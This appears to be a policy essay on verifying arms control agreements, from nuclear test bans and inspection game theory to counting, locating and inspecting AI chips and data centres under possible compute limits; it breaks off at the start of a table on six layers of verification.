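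A working group of the Biological Weapons Convention's members has been discussing how to strengthen the treaty, and compliance and verification is one of the group's seven subjects. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group had only five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained deeply divided over rules on transferring biological materials and technology. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

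### What could an AI agreement limit?

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Any sign that a system was military would probably be hidden in its code. Governments would refuse to show the code because it could reveal the workings of many other systems.

This forecast goes beyond what they tested. Their 24 technologies exclude components such as microprocessors and anything that only improves other weapons, and AI is often used that way. Their forecast is also about rules that restrict military AI but not civilian AI. If an agreement limited every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not need to know whether the resulting model was for military or civilian use.

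How hard AI is to verify therefore depends on what the agreement limits:

| What the rule limits | What outsiders might observe | What checking could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Buildings, power supplies and numbers of chips | Where a country's computing is and how much it has |
| Training runs | Records of what the chips did over weeks or months | How a developer runs its experiments |
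| Model weights | A file, if its owner shows it | The developer's most valuable product |
| Algorithms | Published research | Trade secrets and unpublished ideas |
| Uses | Sometimes the effects | Military plans and operations |

Chips are the most like conventional weapons, because people can count them and large data centres are hard to hide. An AI agreement could limit chips for the same reason that SALT I limited launchers. But one data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the army, so inspectors monitoring how it uses its chips could learn about all three.

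Inspectors could in principle verify a limit on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, by checking records of what the chips did. They would need to distinguish training from the ordinary work of answering users' questions, and to do so before the training run ended.

A trained AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile know there is one fewer missile, but they can't tell from watching an engineer delete a model's file whether other copies exist.

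Limits on algorithms are even harder to verify, because researchers can carry algorithms in their heads. Better algorithms also weaken limits on computing. If they halve the computing needed for a given result every year, then after three years a fixed limit on training compute would allow a model that once needed eight times as much.

Rules about how AI is used come closest to the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. Fujimoto and Benz discuss JADC2, an American strategy for connecting information across the armed forces. Under the strategy, AI is to organise incoming data and speed up commanders' decisions, and one priority is to include nuclear command and control. To check that AI played no part in a decision to launch, a foreign inspector would have to look inside that network, and a government would be very unlikely to let a rival do so.

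Inspectors who did get inside might still not understand what they saw. Researchers are developing methods to work out how AI models function from their internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. They also repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies lead its development, it is digital, and it advances faster than diplomats negotiate. The point about AI being digital applies much better to weights and algorithms than to data centres.

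### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons show how hard it is to verify a rule about use. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN group of government experts on these weapons (GGE on LAWS), describes them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A drone that a person steers by video link and a drone that chooses its own targets can have the same body, camera and warhead and differ only in their software.

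Such a drone therefore looks the same from the outside whether or not it is autonomous, so examining its exterior should leave an inspector as suspicious as before. Examining the software would reveal more, but only about that drone on that day, since the owner could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession and watch for the effects of banned behaviour. Other states could respond only after the damage was done, but nobody would have to open a factory to inspectors. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach by banning the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. This approach is harder to apply to autonomous weapons, because a gas attack causes recognisable injuries, while an autonomous strike leaves the same crater as one that a person ordered.

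Observers may sometimes have indirect evidence. If drones kept hitting moving vehicles despite radio jamming, observers might suspect that no operator was involved. But an operator can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect.

One possible remedy is a tamper-evident record of human decisions. Each time an operator approved a target, the control station would save what the operator saw, who approved the target and when. It would compute a hash of the record, a short string of characters that would come out different if anyone altered the record, and send only the hash to an international body. If another state later questioned a strike, the attacker would hand over its record of that strike, and the body would check whether it matched the hash.

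A matching hash would show that nobody had changed the record since the strike, but not that the record was true. Software could have given the approval in the operator's name. A real operator might approve whatever the machine suggested, and at 120 targets an hour would have only 30 seconds to consider each one. Even an honest state might not want to hand over a record that showed how well its sensors work.

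The records would also not cover weapons that do not keep them. Armed forces want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and the weapon then cannot receive approval. A state could follow the rules for years in peacetime and install autonomous software when a war began.

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have not got as far as choosing a verification method. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text says that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped references to traceability, explainability, predictability and reliability, and to the weapons' design and development.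 Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards how a weapon came to strike, which a record of human decisions would provide.

Governments also disagree about what human control requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. An inspector could hardly check compliance with a requirement that the parties understand so differently.

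The convention that hosts the talks, which restricts certain conventional weapons, held a review conference in November 2026. Seven countries proposed that it start negotiating rules for autonomous weapons, but the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They settled on two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

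Vaynman and Volpe would predict this outcome for a technology in the dead zone, but the public dispute was about whether new binding rules are needed, not about verification. Russia and the United States oppose such rules, arguing that existing law is enough, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Campaigners say that the leading developers of these weapons simply want to avoid restrictions. Either reason could block a treaty even if verification were easy. Many of the states that want a treaty are ready to negotiate one before anybody has shown how to verify it, as governments did for biological weapons in 1972.

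The expert group will now draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

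## How much verification is enough?

Ticket inspectors do not check every passenger on every train. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60, a passenger who cares only about money will buy a ticket whenever the chance of meeting an inspector is above about 5%. Arms inspections can work in the same way. Suppose a state gains g from a violation nobody notices and loses b if others catch it. Cheating does not pay when

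Detection probability > g / (g + b)

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain from cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| Ten times as large | 9% |
| Four times as large | 20% |
| The same | 50% |
| A quarter as large | 80% |
| A tenth as large | 91% |

Inspections can deter cheating even if they miss most violations. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, a clean report barely lowers suspicion. But if the loss from getting caught is more than ten times the gain from cheating, a party can expect to lose by cheating, and an observer who knows this has less reason to be suspicious even before the inspection.

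Deterrence depends on how likely the potential cheat thinks detection is, and outsiders can only guess at g and b. A ruler who thinks that only a bomb will keep him in power may accept a very high risk of being caught. The chance of discovery also depends on how long the cheating lasts. A secret programme with a 10% chance of discovery each year has a 65% chance of being discovered within ten years, though far less if the same hiding place works every year.

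### Keeping the other side guessing

In the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need, mathematicians began to study how to use a limited number of them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends an early model by Melvin Dresher.

Suppose an inspector can make one visit in three months, and the other side notices when it happens. The other side gains 1 if it commits a violation in a month when the inspector is away, and loses 1 if the inspector is there. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the other side picks another month and gains 1 for certain.

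Choosing among the three months with equal chances is better, but the other side can wait for the visit and then violate safely. This works unless the inspector comes in the last month, so the other side still gains two-thirds on average. Because an inspection deters only until it is used, the best plan under von Stengel's formulas makes the last month the most likely, with a 25% chance of a visit in each of the first two months and a 50% chance in the last. The other side then gains one half on average, whether it violates at once or waits.

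The inspector should keep the date of a visit secret but can gain by announcing how likely a visit is. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 1 and, if there is a violation to find, saves a loss of 10. The other side gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 4 if caught, so a 20% chance of a visit is just enough to deter it. Without an announcement, the inspector would stop visiting if the other side never cheated, and the other side would then start to cheat. The only stable outcome in that case is that the other side cheats 10% of the time and the inspector visits 20% of the time.

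Now suppose the inspector publicly commits to a 21% chance of a visit. The other side no longer gains by cheating, so it always complies. The inspector makes about as many visits as before, but its average loss falls from 1 to 0.21. Von Stengel finds that this also works over many periods, where an inspector who can commit to a random schedule makes the other side comply for as long as any inspections remain.

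The commitment to inspect has to be credible, because each visit to a state that always complies looks like a waste of money. An international agency with its own budget and a duty to inspect can solve much of this problem.

The game theorist Michael Maschler proposed that the inspecting side should state, before it sees any evidence, how much it will need to make an accusation. O'Neill objects that a government would then sometimes have to accuse a partner it believed innocent and damage a treaty it wanted to keep. A sensible government would be tempted to go back on its word, and the other side would know this.

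### Samples and false accusations

If a country has 100 sites and inspectors visit 20 at random, they have a 20% chance of finding a violation confined to one site. If there are violations at five sites, they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one. Twenty visits can therefore deter a five-site programme even if the loss from getting caught is only half the gain from going undetected. To deter a violation at one site, the loss would have to be four times the gain.

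More visits also produce more false alarms. If each visit to an innocent site has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, 20 visits to a fully compliant country have about an 18% chance of producing at least one. To be 90% sure of finding a violation at one site, inspectors would have to visit 90 of the 100 sites, which would raise the chance of a false alarm in a compliant country to about 60%.

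Accusing innocent states also weakens deterrence, because a state that expects an accusation anyway has less to lose by cheating. If an accusation costs an innocent state as much as a guilty one, and f is the chance of a false accusation, cheating does not pay when

Probability of accusing a cheat > (g + f × b) / (g + b)

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from cheating undetected, deterrence requires a 20% chance of detection, assuming there are no false accusations. If a compliant party has an 18% chance of being falsely accused, the required chance of detection rises to 34%.

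A second test can remove most of these false alarms. If inspectors retest every site that set off an alarm, and errors in the two tests are independent, the chance that any of 20 innocent sites fails both is about 0.2%. Retesting does not help if some lawful process at the site would set off the alarm every time.

### Better systems, murkier evidence

O'Neill thinks officials in the Reagan administration were wrong to aim for verification that would leave as little ambiguity as possible. In his model, a government watches an indicator that reads either "guilty" or "innocent" and then decides whether to accuse. The other side knows how good the indicator is when it decides whether to cheat.

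| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" when there is a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" when there is none | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the other side cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it cheated, after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it cheated, after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

The improved indicator is better in both respects, and a "guilty" reading from it is much stronger evidence. A violation makes that reading 7.6 times as likely, compared with 1.5 times for the original. But the other side now cheats so rarely that a "guilty" reading only brings the odds of a violation to even, leaving the government undecided.

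Cheating drops because the improved indicator raises the deterrence threshold. O'Neill assumes that a cheat loses 1 if accused and that its gain if not accused is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With the original indicator, the government accuses about 32% of cheats, which deters any state that would gain less than 0.47. With the improved one, it accuses 47%, which deters any state that would gain less than 0.88.

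Better verification can even lead to slightly more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, a new indicator halves the rate of false alarms but catches barely any more violations. The government responds by accusing less readily, and cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides still prefer the new indicator. A real system of this kind might involve drilling for radioactivity wherever seismometers suggested a nuclear test. It would miss some tests but almost never lead to a false accusation.

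These numbers show what is possible rather than typical. They also depend on the other side knowing how good the indicator is. Governments often keep their sensors' abilities secret, which may protect the sensors but makes them less of a deterrent.

### Working standards

The IAEA sets targets for how much missing material it should be able to detect, and how soon. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb. The agency puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Iran's 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, hence the estimate of about ten weapons.

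The timeliness target depends on how much work the material would need before it could go into a bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for either material in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

Both targets are compromises. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than one significant quantity. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so inspectors could meet the one-month target and still detect the diversion after the parts were made.

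Large plants are also difficult to verify. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals, which can show that somebody moved material even when measurements cannot.

According to O'Neill, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations wanted verification that allowed a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. Officials under Nixon and Carter called this "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration thought this standard was too lax and asked for "effective" verification. In 1985 it told Congress that it would accept only strict compliance with every provision.

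When the Reagan administration had to defend its own treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it used the old standard under a new name, "effective" verification. In 1988, the negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification would be effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit of it.

People can still disagree about what is militarily significant. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a serious matter under a standard of strict compliance, but it might hardly have counted under Nitze's.

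### After detection

Detection deters violations only if the violator suffers for them. The strategist Fred Iklé made this point in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?", writing that the political and military consequences of a violation are what count because they decide whether the violator gains in the end. Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state, quoted the passage in his February 2026 speech in Geneva, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

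Inspectors can raise the detection probability in the formula, but b depends on how governments respond. If governments would act on only half of the violations they detected, a 40% detection probability would deter no better than a 20% probability would if they acted on every one.

Germany's rearmament shows what can happen when the response to a violation is weak. In March 1935, Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Because he announced this publicly, other countries didn't need inspectors to detect it. Three months later, Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a much larger fleet than Versailles did.

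Washington responded slowly to the new Russian missile that it said violated the treaty on intermediate-range forces. It accused Russia publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Leaving a treaty punishes a violator only if the violator was better off with it. In his speech, DiNanno said that American missiles of the formerly banned range were now close to deployment. Russia will therefore face weapons that the treaty had kept away, but it is also free to build more of its own.

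### Three inspections or seven?

Since the 1950s, governments have argued about how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and outlined a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring posts, with on-site inspections for events the posts could not identify. Within months, data from new American tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought.

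In 1959, the American physicist Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that a large enough underground cavity could muffle an explosion, making its seismic signal about 300 times smaller. The United States tried this in 1966 with a small nuclear explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi. The signal shrank by a factor of about 70, far less than predicted but enough to hide a small test.

By early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about the number of on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Suppose seismometers recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, and five were nuclear tests. Three visits chosen at random would have a 28% chance of reaching the site of at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Real inspectors would improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might reach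 the right place and still find nothing.

On these figures, three visits would deter testing if the harm to Moscow from getting caught were at least 2.6 times the benefit of the tests, and seven would if it were at least 0.8 times the benefit. The choice between three and seven would matter only if the harm fell between those two levels. Seismologists could estimate the number of tremors, but they had no special knowledge of how much Moscow wanted to test or how much it feared getting caught.

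Nancy Gallagher argues that how much verification is enough is a political choice. The amount people demand depends on how much they think the treaty is worth and how dangerous they think the other side is. Better instruments do not end the disagreement, because an opponent of the treaty can always point to an explosion too small for the instruments to detect.

The outcome in 1963 mostly supports her. In August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground, as many weapons scientists and officers on both sides wanted. The three countries could already detect the banned kinds of test without inspectors, so technology limited their choices even if politics decided among them.

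Scientists kept working on the technical problem even when a complete ban was unlikely. In 1976, following a Swedish proposal, the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Experts from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries took part. They held worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. The group had to work out what a network could detect, but not whether that would be enough for a treaty. This limit on its task probably made it easier for rivals to keep cooperating.

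When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, they could build on the group's prototype. The treaty's network will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 had been certified by February 2026, according to the CTBTO, the organisation that runs it. The network uses seismometers and sensors for underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

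The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it by 51 to 48 in 1999, and verification was one of the main objections. The treaty now has 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it has still not entered into force.

### The accusations of 2026

In his speech, DiNanno said that Russia had broken its moratorium by conducting "supercritical" tests, in which a chain reaction sustains itself, but he gave no date, place or size. He was more specific about China, giving the date of 22 June 2020 and saying that the Chinese army had hidden its tests because it recognised that they violated its commitments.

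China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies", according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

Russia had faced a similar accusation in 2019 and categorically denied it. A report by the state news agency TASS, *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*, adds that the test-ban organisation confirmed at the time that Russia was keeping its moratorium. The organisation's monitoring network could not have shown this, because a supercritical experiment might release only as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, half a million times less than the smallest explosion the network can reliably identify. The lack of a detection is therefore almost no evidence for or against the charge.

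The parties may also disagree about what the treaty bans. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, told NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions. But senior advisers to the test-ban organisation insisted in a statement published by the CTBTO (2019) that all signatories share a "zero-yield" understanding, under which every nuclear test explosion is illegal. If Lewis is right, Russia or China might sincerely deny the US accusation while doing what it describes.

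On the charge against China, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department described a single explosion, but the CTBTO's published positions for the two small events it detected are about 60 kilometres apart. This does not refute Yeaw, because one event could have been natural and positions based on such faint signals are rough.

According to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, Yeaw said the size of the test was unclear but the data suggested about 10 tons. If the explosion was muffled and only appeared to be that size, it could really have been 200 to 400 tons. This would fit DiNanno's claim that China was preparing tests in the hundreds of tons. But the calculation assumes that there was a test, so it is not independent evidence of one.

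Proving that an explosion took place would not prove that it was nuclear. PISM (2026), a Polish institute of international affairs, notes that American analysts might have mistaken a large conventional explosion, or a permitted experiment without a chain reaction, for a nuclear test. It also thinks the analysts were probably very confident, because no authorised member of Congress has disputed their findings. That is weak support, since few members can check such work and most have little reason to try. PISM concludes that the passage of time and the lack of on-site inspections make the dispute hard to resolve.

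If the treaty were in force, a member could request an inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve. Inspectors could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, collapsed ground or a hidden cavity. A circle of that area centred on one of the two positions would not include the other. The best time to search would have been the weeks after the tremor, because some of the most revealing gases decay quickly.

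The NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September, mainly to study muffled tests. It recorded ground movement, and it also released tracers and sampled for them to learn what signs other than shaking might escape from such a test.

Whether the present network is good enough depends on what the treaty is for. A state that wants to develop a powerful new type of warhead would probably need tests large enough for the network to detect, although an experienced nuclear power might learn something useful from smaller ones. The network may therefore be adequate by Nitze's standard. But if the treaty is meant to stop every chain reaction, no network of distant sensors is nearly adequate.

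Yeaw takes the stricter view. According to TASS, he said that very small tests escape detection and that this makes the treaty "basically a fig leaf". But giving up the treaty would not make those tests easier to detect, and bringing it into force would at least add inspections.

*US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports Yeaw as saying that the United States was ready to respond to Chinese and Russian low-yield tests with matching tests of its own. This might deter a state that values the moratorium. But the United States has conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China has declared 45, so Chinese weapons designers may have more to learn from a return to testing than American ones do. If China's leaders see it that way, American tests would be more of an opportunity than a punishment, and even perfect monitoring would not deter them.

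Russia, which withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023, has promised to respond in kind. In November 2026, its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov called on the nuclear powers to strictly observe their moratoria but warned of "proportionate" countermeasures if any of them tested (Comănescu, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, 2026). Later that month, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

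## Can the computing behind advanced AI be counted and watched?

Suppose governments agreed that nobody may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) without declaring it first. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, also used training compute as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be.

Under this rule, inspectors would need evidence of what the computers did during each declared training run. A developer may be able to give this evidence without revealing its secrets. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, to make sure that nobody was training a large model without declaring it.

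Rules of this kind usually target compute because the other ingredients of a model are harder to track. Data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, builds its proposal around compute for this reason. According to Scher and Thiergart, only a handful of companies design advanced chips, and fewer than 20 plants make them. They think governments could probably prevent secret chip production for years by also tracking the specialised machines that these plants need.

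### How large would a secret cluster have to be?

A cluster is a group of chips that work together on one task. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, and that training achieves 40% of this because the chips spend time waiting for data. Then

Training time = 10²⁶ / (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

Suppose also that each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.5 kilowatts.

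| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 1.5 megawatts |
| 10,000 | About 290 days | 15 megawatts |
| 100,000 | About 29 days | 150 megawatts |

A cluster of 1,000 chips poses little threat to the rule, because it would take eight years to train the model, which would be long out of date by then. A cluster of 100,000 could finish within a month, but it would use as much electricity as about 120,000 American homes. A cluster of 10,000 is the hardest for inspectors to deal with, because it could break the rule in under ten months and, at about $30,000 a chip, would cost $300 million, which many governments could afford.

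### Following chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips from the factory onward. Each plant would report the chips it made, and each owner would register where it kept them and update the entry after a sale. In 2024 they thought a regulator could set up such a registry within a year. Inspectors could then check the records by tracing a random sample of chips from manufacture to scrapping.

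Even a small gap in the records would matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If the records were wrong about 1% of 2 million chips, 20,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for two clusters of 10,000. The errors would come from missing or false entries, not from imprecise measurements as at a large plutonium plant.

The largest gap is the millions of chips that companies sold before any registry existed. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. The makers' sales records, declarations by owners and intelligence work could locate many of these chips, but the missing ones would probably include those a cheat most wanted to keep. Old chips matter less as faster ones replace them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a new type of chip takes more than a year to make up most of the world's AI computing.

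### Checking where a chip is

A registry shows where a chip should be. A server in a known place can check where it actually is, without a visit, by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent came from no more than about 200 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow the area further. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The weakness of this method is that anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from somewhere else.

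Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not always Singapore from southern Malaysia, or one data centre from its neighbour. The method also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, which could be a company renting computing from the other side of the world.

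In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips with built-in secure location checks were at least two years away. They thought engineers could develop an add-on for existing chips, a small secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, in one to two years, then produce and fit it in another year. Location checks are now on sale, but Voltgrid News reports that well-resourced adversaries could still fake a chip's location.

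### Chip tracking in American law

American lawmakers want location checks to stop buyers from smuggling chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require them for advanced AI chips sold abroad. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet voted on the latest one.

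The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept regular audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from an American company that controls the chips, as alternatives to the timed signals described above. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the committee's version requires audits to be "periodic" but not random. An owner who knew the date could return missing chips in time for the audit, just as a cheat can plan around an arms inspector who always comes in the same month. The committee's version also gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement.

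In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements for tracking chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

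On 30 November, Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for confirming what the chips are and where they are. *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, the tool also supports attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and configuration. The H100 is from an older generation and lacks this feature.

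Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but no outsider has checked that figure. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that the company shipped almost 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It has not said when the new requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has disclosed no penalties.

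The Commerce Department has begun to regulate remote rental separately. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Operators may also need a licence to start serving such companies with chips they already have.

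These measures would be useful practice for a treaty, but they apply to only one side, because the Act covers chips that leave the United States. An agreement between the United States and China would also require tracking the chips in American data centres and those that Chinese companies make for themselves. Neither government would be likely to accept a tool that reports to a company from the other country.

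### Satellites and power data

Satellite images can show a new building, its power lines and its cooling equipment, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. Data from the power grid may show how much electricity it uses. Governments can collect much of this now without anyone's consent, but it does not show what the computers are doing. Electricity use alone does not identify a data center either, because many factories also use 15 megawatts.

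There are also tens of thousands of data centres in the world, and Scher and Thiergart think that only a small fraction hold AI chips. Suppose a country has 2,000 data centres, one of which contains a secret cluster. If analysts would flag that one 80% of the time, but also flag 5% of the others, they will have about 100 false alarms to investigate. The chance that any particular flagged data centre contains the cluster will be less than 1%. Inspectors can therefore use images and power data to decide where to look, but such evidence is poor grounds for an accusation.

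Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings may work if the rule covers only very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they expect AI chips to be too easy to hide among other computers, so they would rely on tracking the chips. Baker and colleagues similarly class satellite images as a supplement, because a determined state could evade them. But evasion usually takes more money and more contractors, so more people would know about it.

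### Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately if the host agreed. They would count the chips, compare them with the registry and leave security cameras to show whether any chips moved between visits. Scher and Thiergart recommend this approach until secure location checks are ready.

Counting works well even if inspectors look at only a few chips. Suppose a data centre claims to have 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 10,000 elsewhere. If inspectors pick 50 entries from the registry at random and ask to see those chips, they have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 were missing, they would need to check about 300 entries for a 95% chance. But sampling the registry cannot reveal chips that were never registered.

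AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff and questioned them could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide, like getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is reasonable for a known data centre, where inspectors would be on site, but this approach doesn't help them find a secret one.

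A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk manageable because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But those bases held weapons that could strike back, unlike the Iranian enrichment plants bombed in 2025. A country with few ways to deter an attack has more reason to fear declaring its data centres.

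### Limiting the links between chips

Some data centres mainly run finished models to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between their chips so that the chips can still do this work but cannot take part in a large training run. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside.

Suppose such a group produces 100,000 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters long, so the outside link has to carry 0.4 megabytes a second. But to train a model with a trillion weights, many groups would normally have to exchange updates for all the weights repeatedly. One full exchange, at two terabytes, would take about 58 days on the same link. A group training alone would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

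Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. They would have to watch the equipment to make sure nobody reconnected it. The limit also weakens as researchers find ways to train models with less communication between chips.

### What employees know

Inspectors using technical methods have to find a secret cluster from the outside, but the people who build and run it know where it is. Inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies, or make it easier and safer for employees to come forward. Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing staff some of what their employer has declared. An engineer who knew that a training run had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would then notice if the company had declared half as many. Regular in-person meetings with staff would make it harder for a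 government to keep potential whistleblowers away from inspectors, and rewards might encourage staff to speak up. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, lists 287 contributors. If a secret project had that many staff and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would report it. If each had only a 0.1% chance, the chance of a report would fall to 25%. With 20 staff and a 1% chance each, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues warn that projects may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

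The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt the higher figure, because its scale stayed secret for years even though it employed tens of thousands of people. Those employees had no safe way to reach a foreign inspector, so a formal programme that provides one might do better. But a government willing to break a treaty may also be willing to threaten employees' families.

### Six layers of verification

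Baker and colleagues group related methods like these into six layers, each of which could check compliance by itself if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
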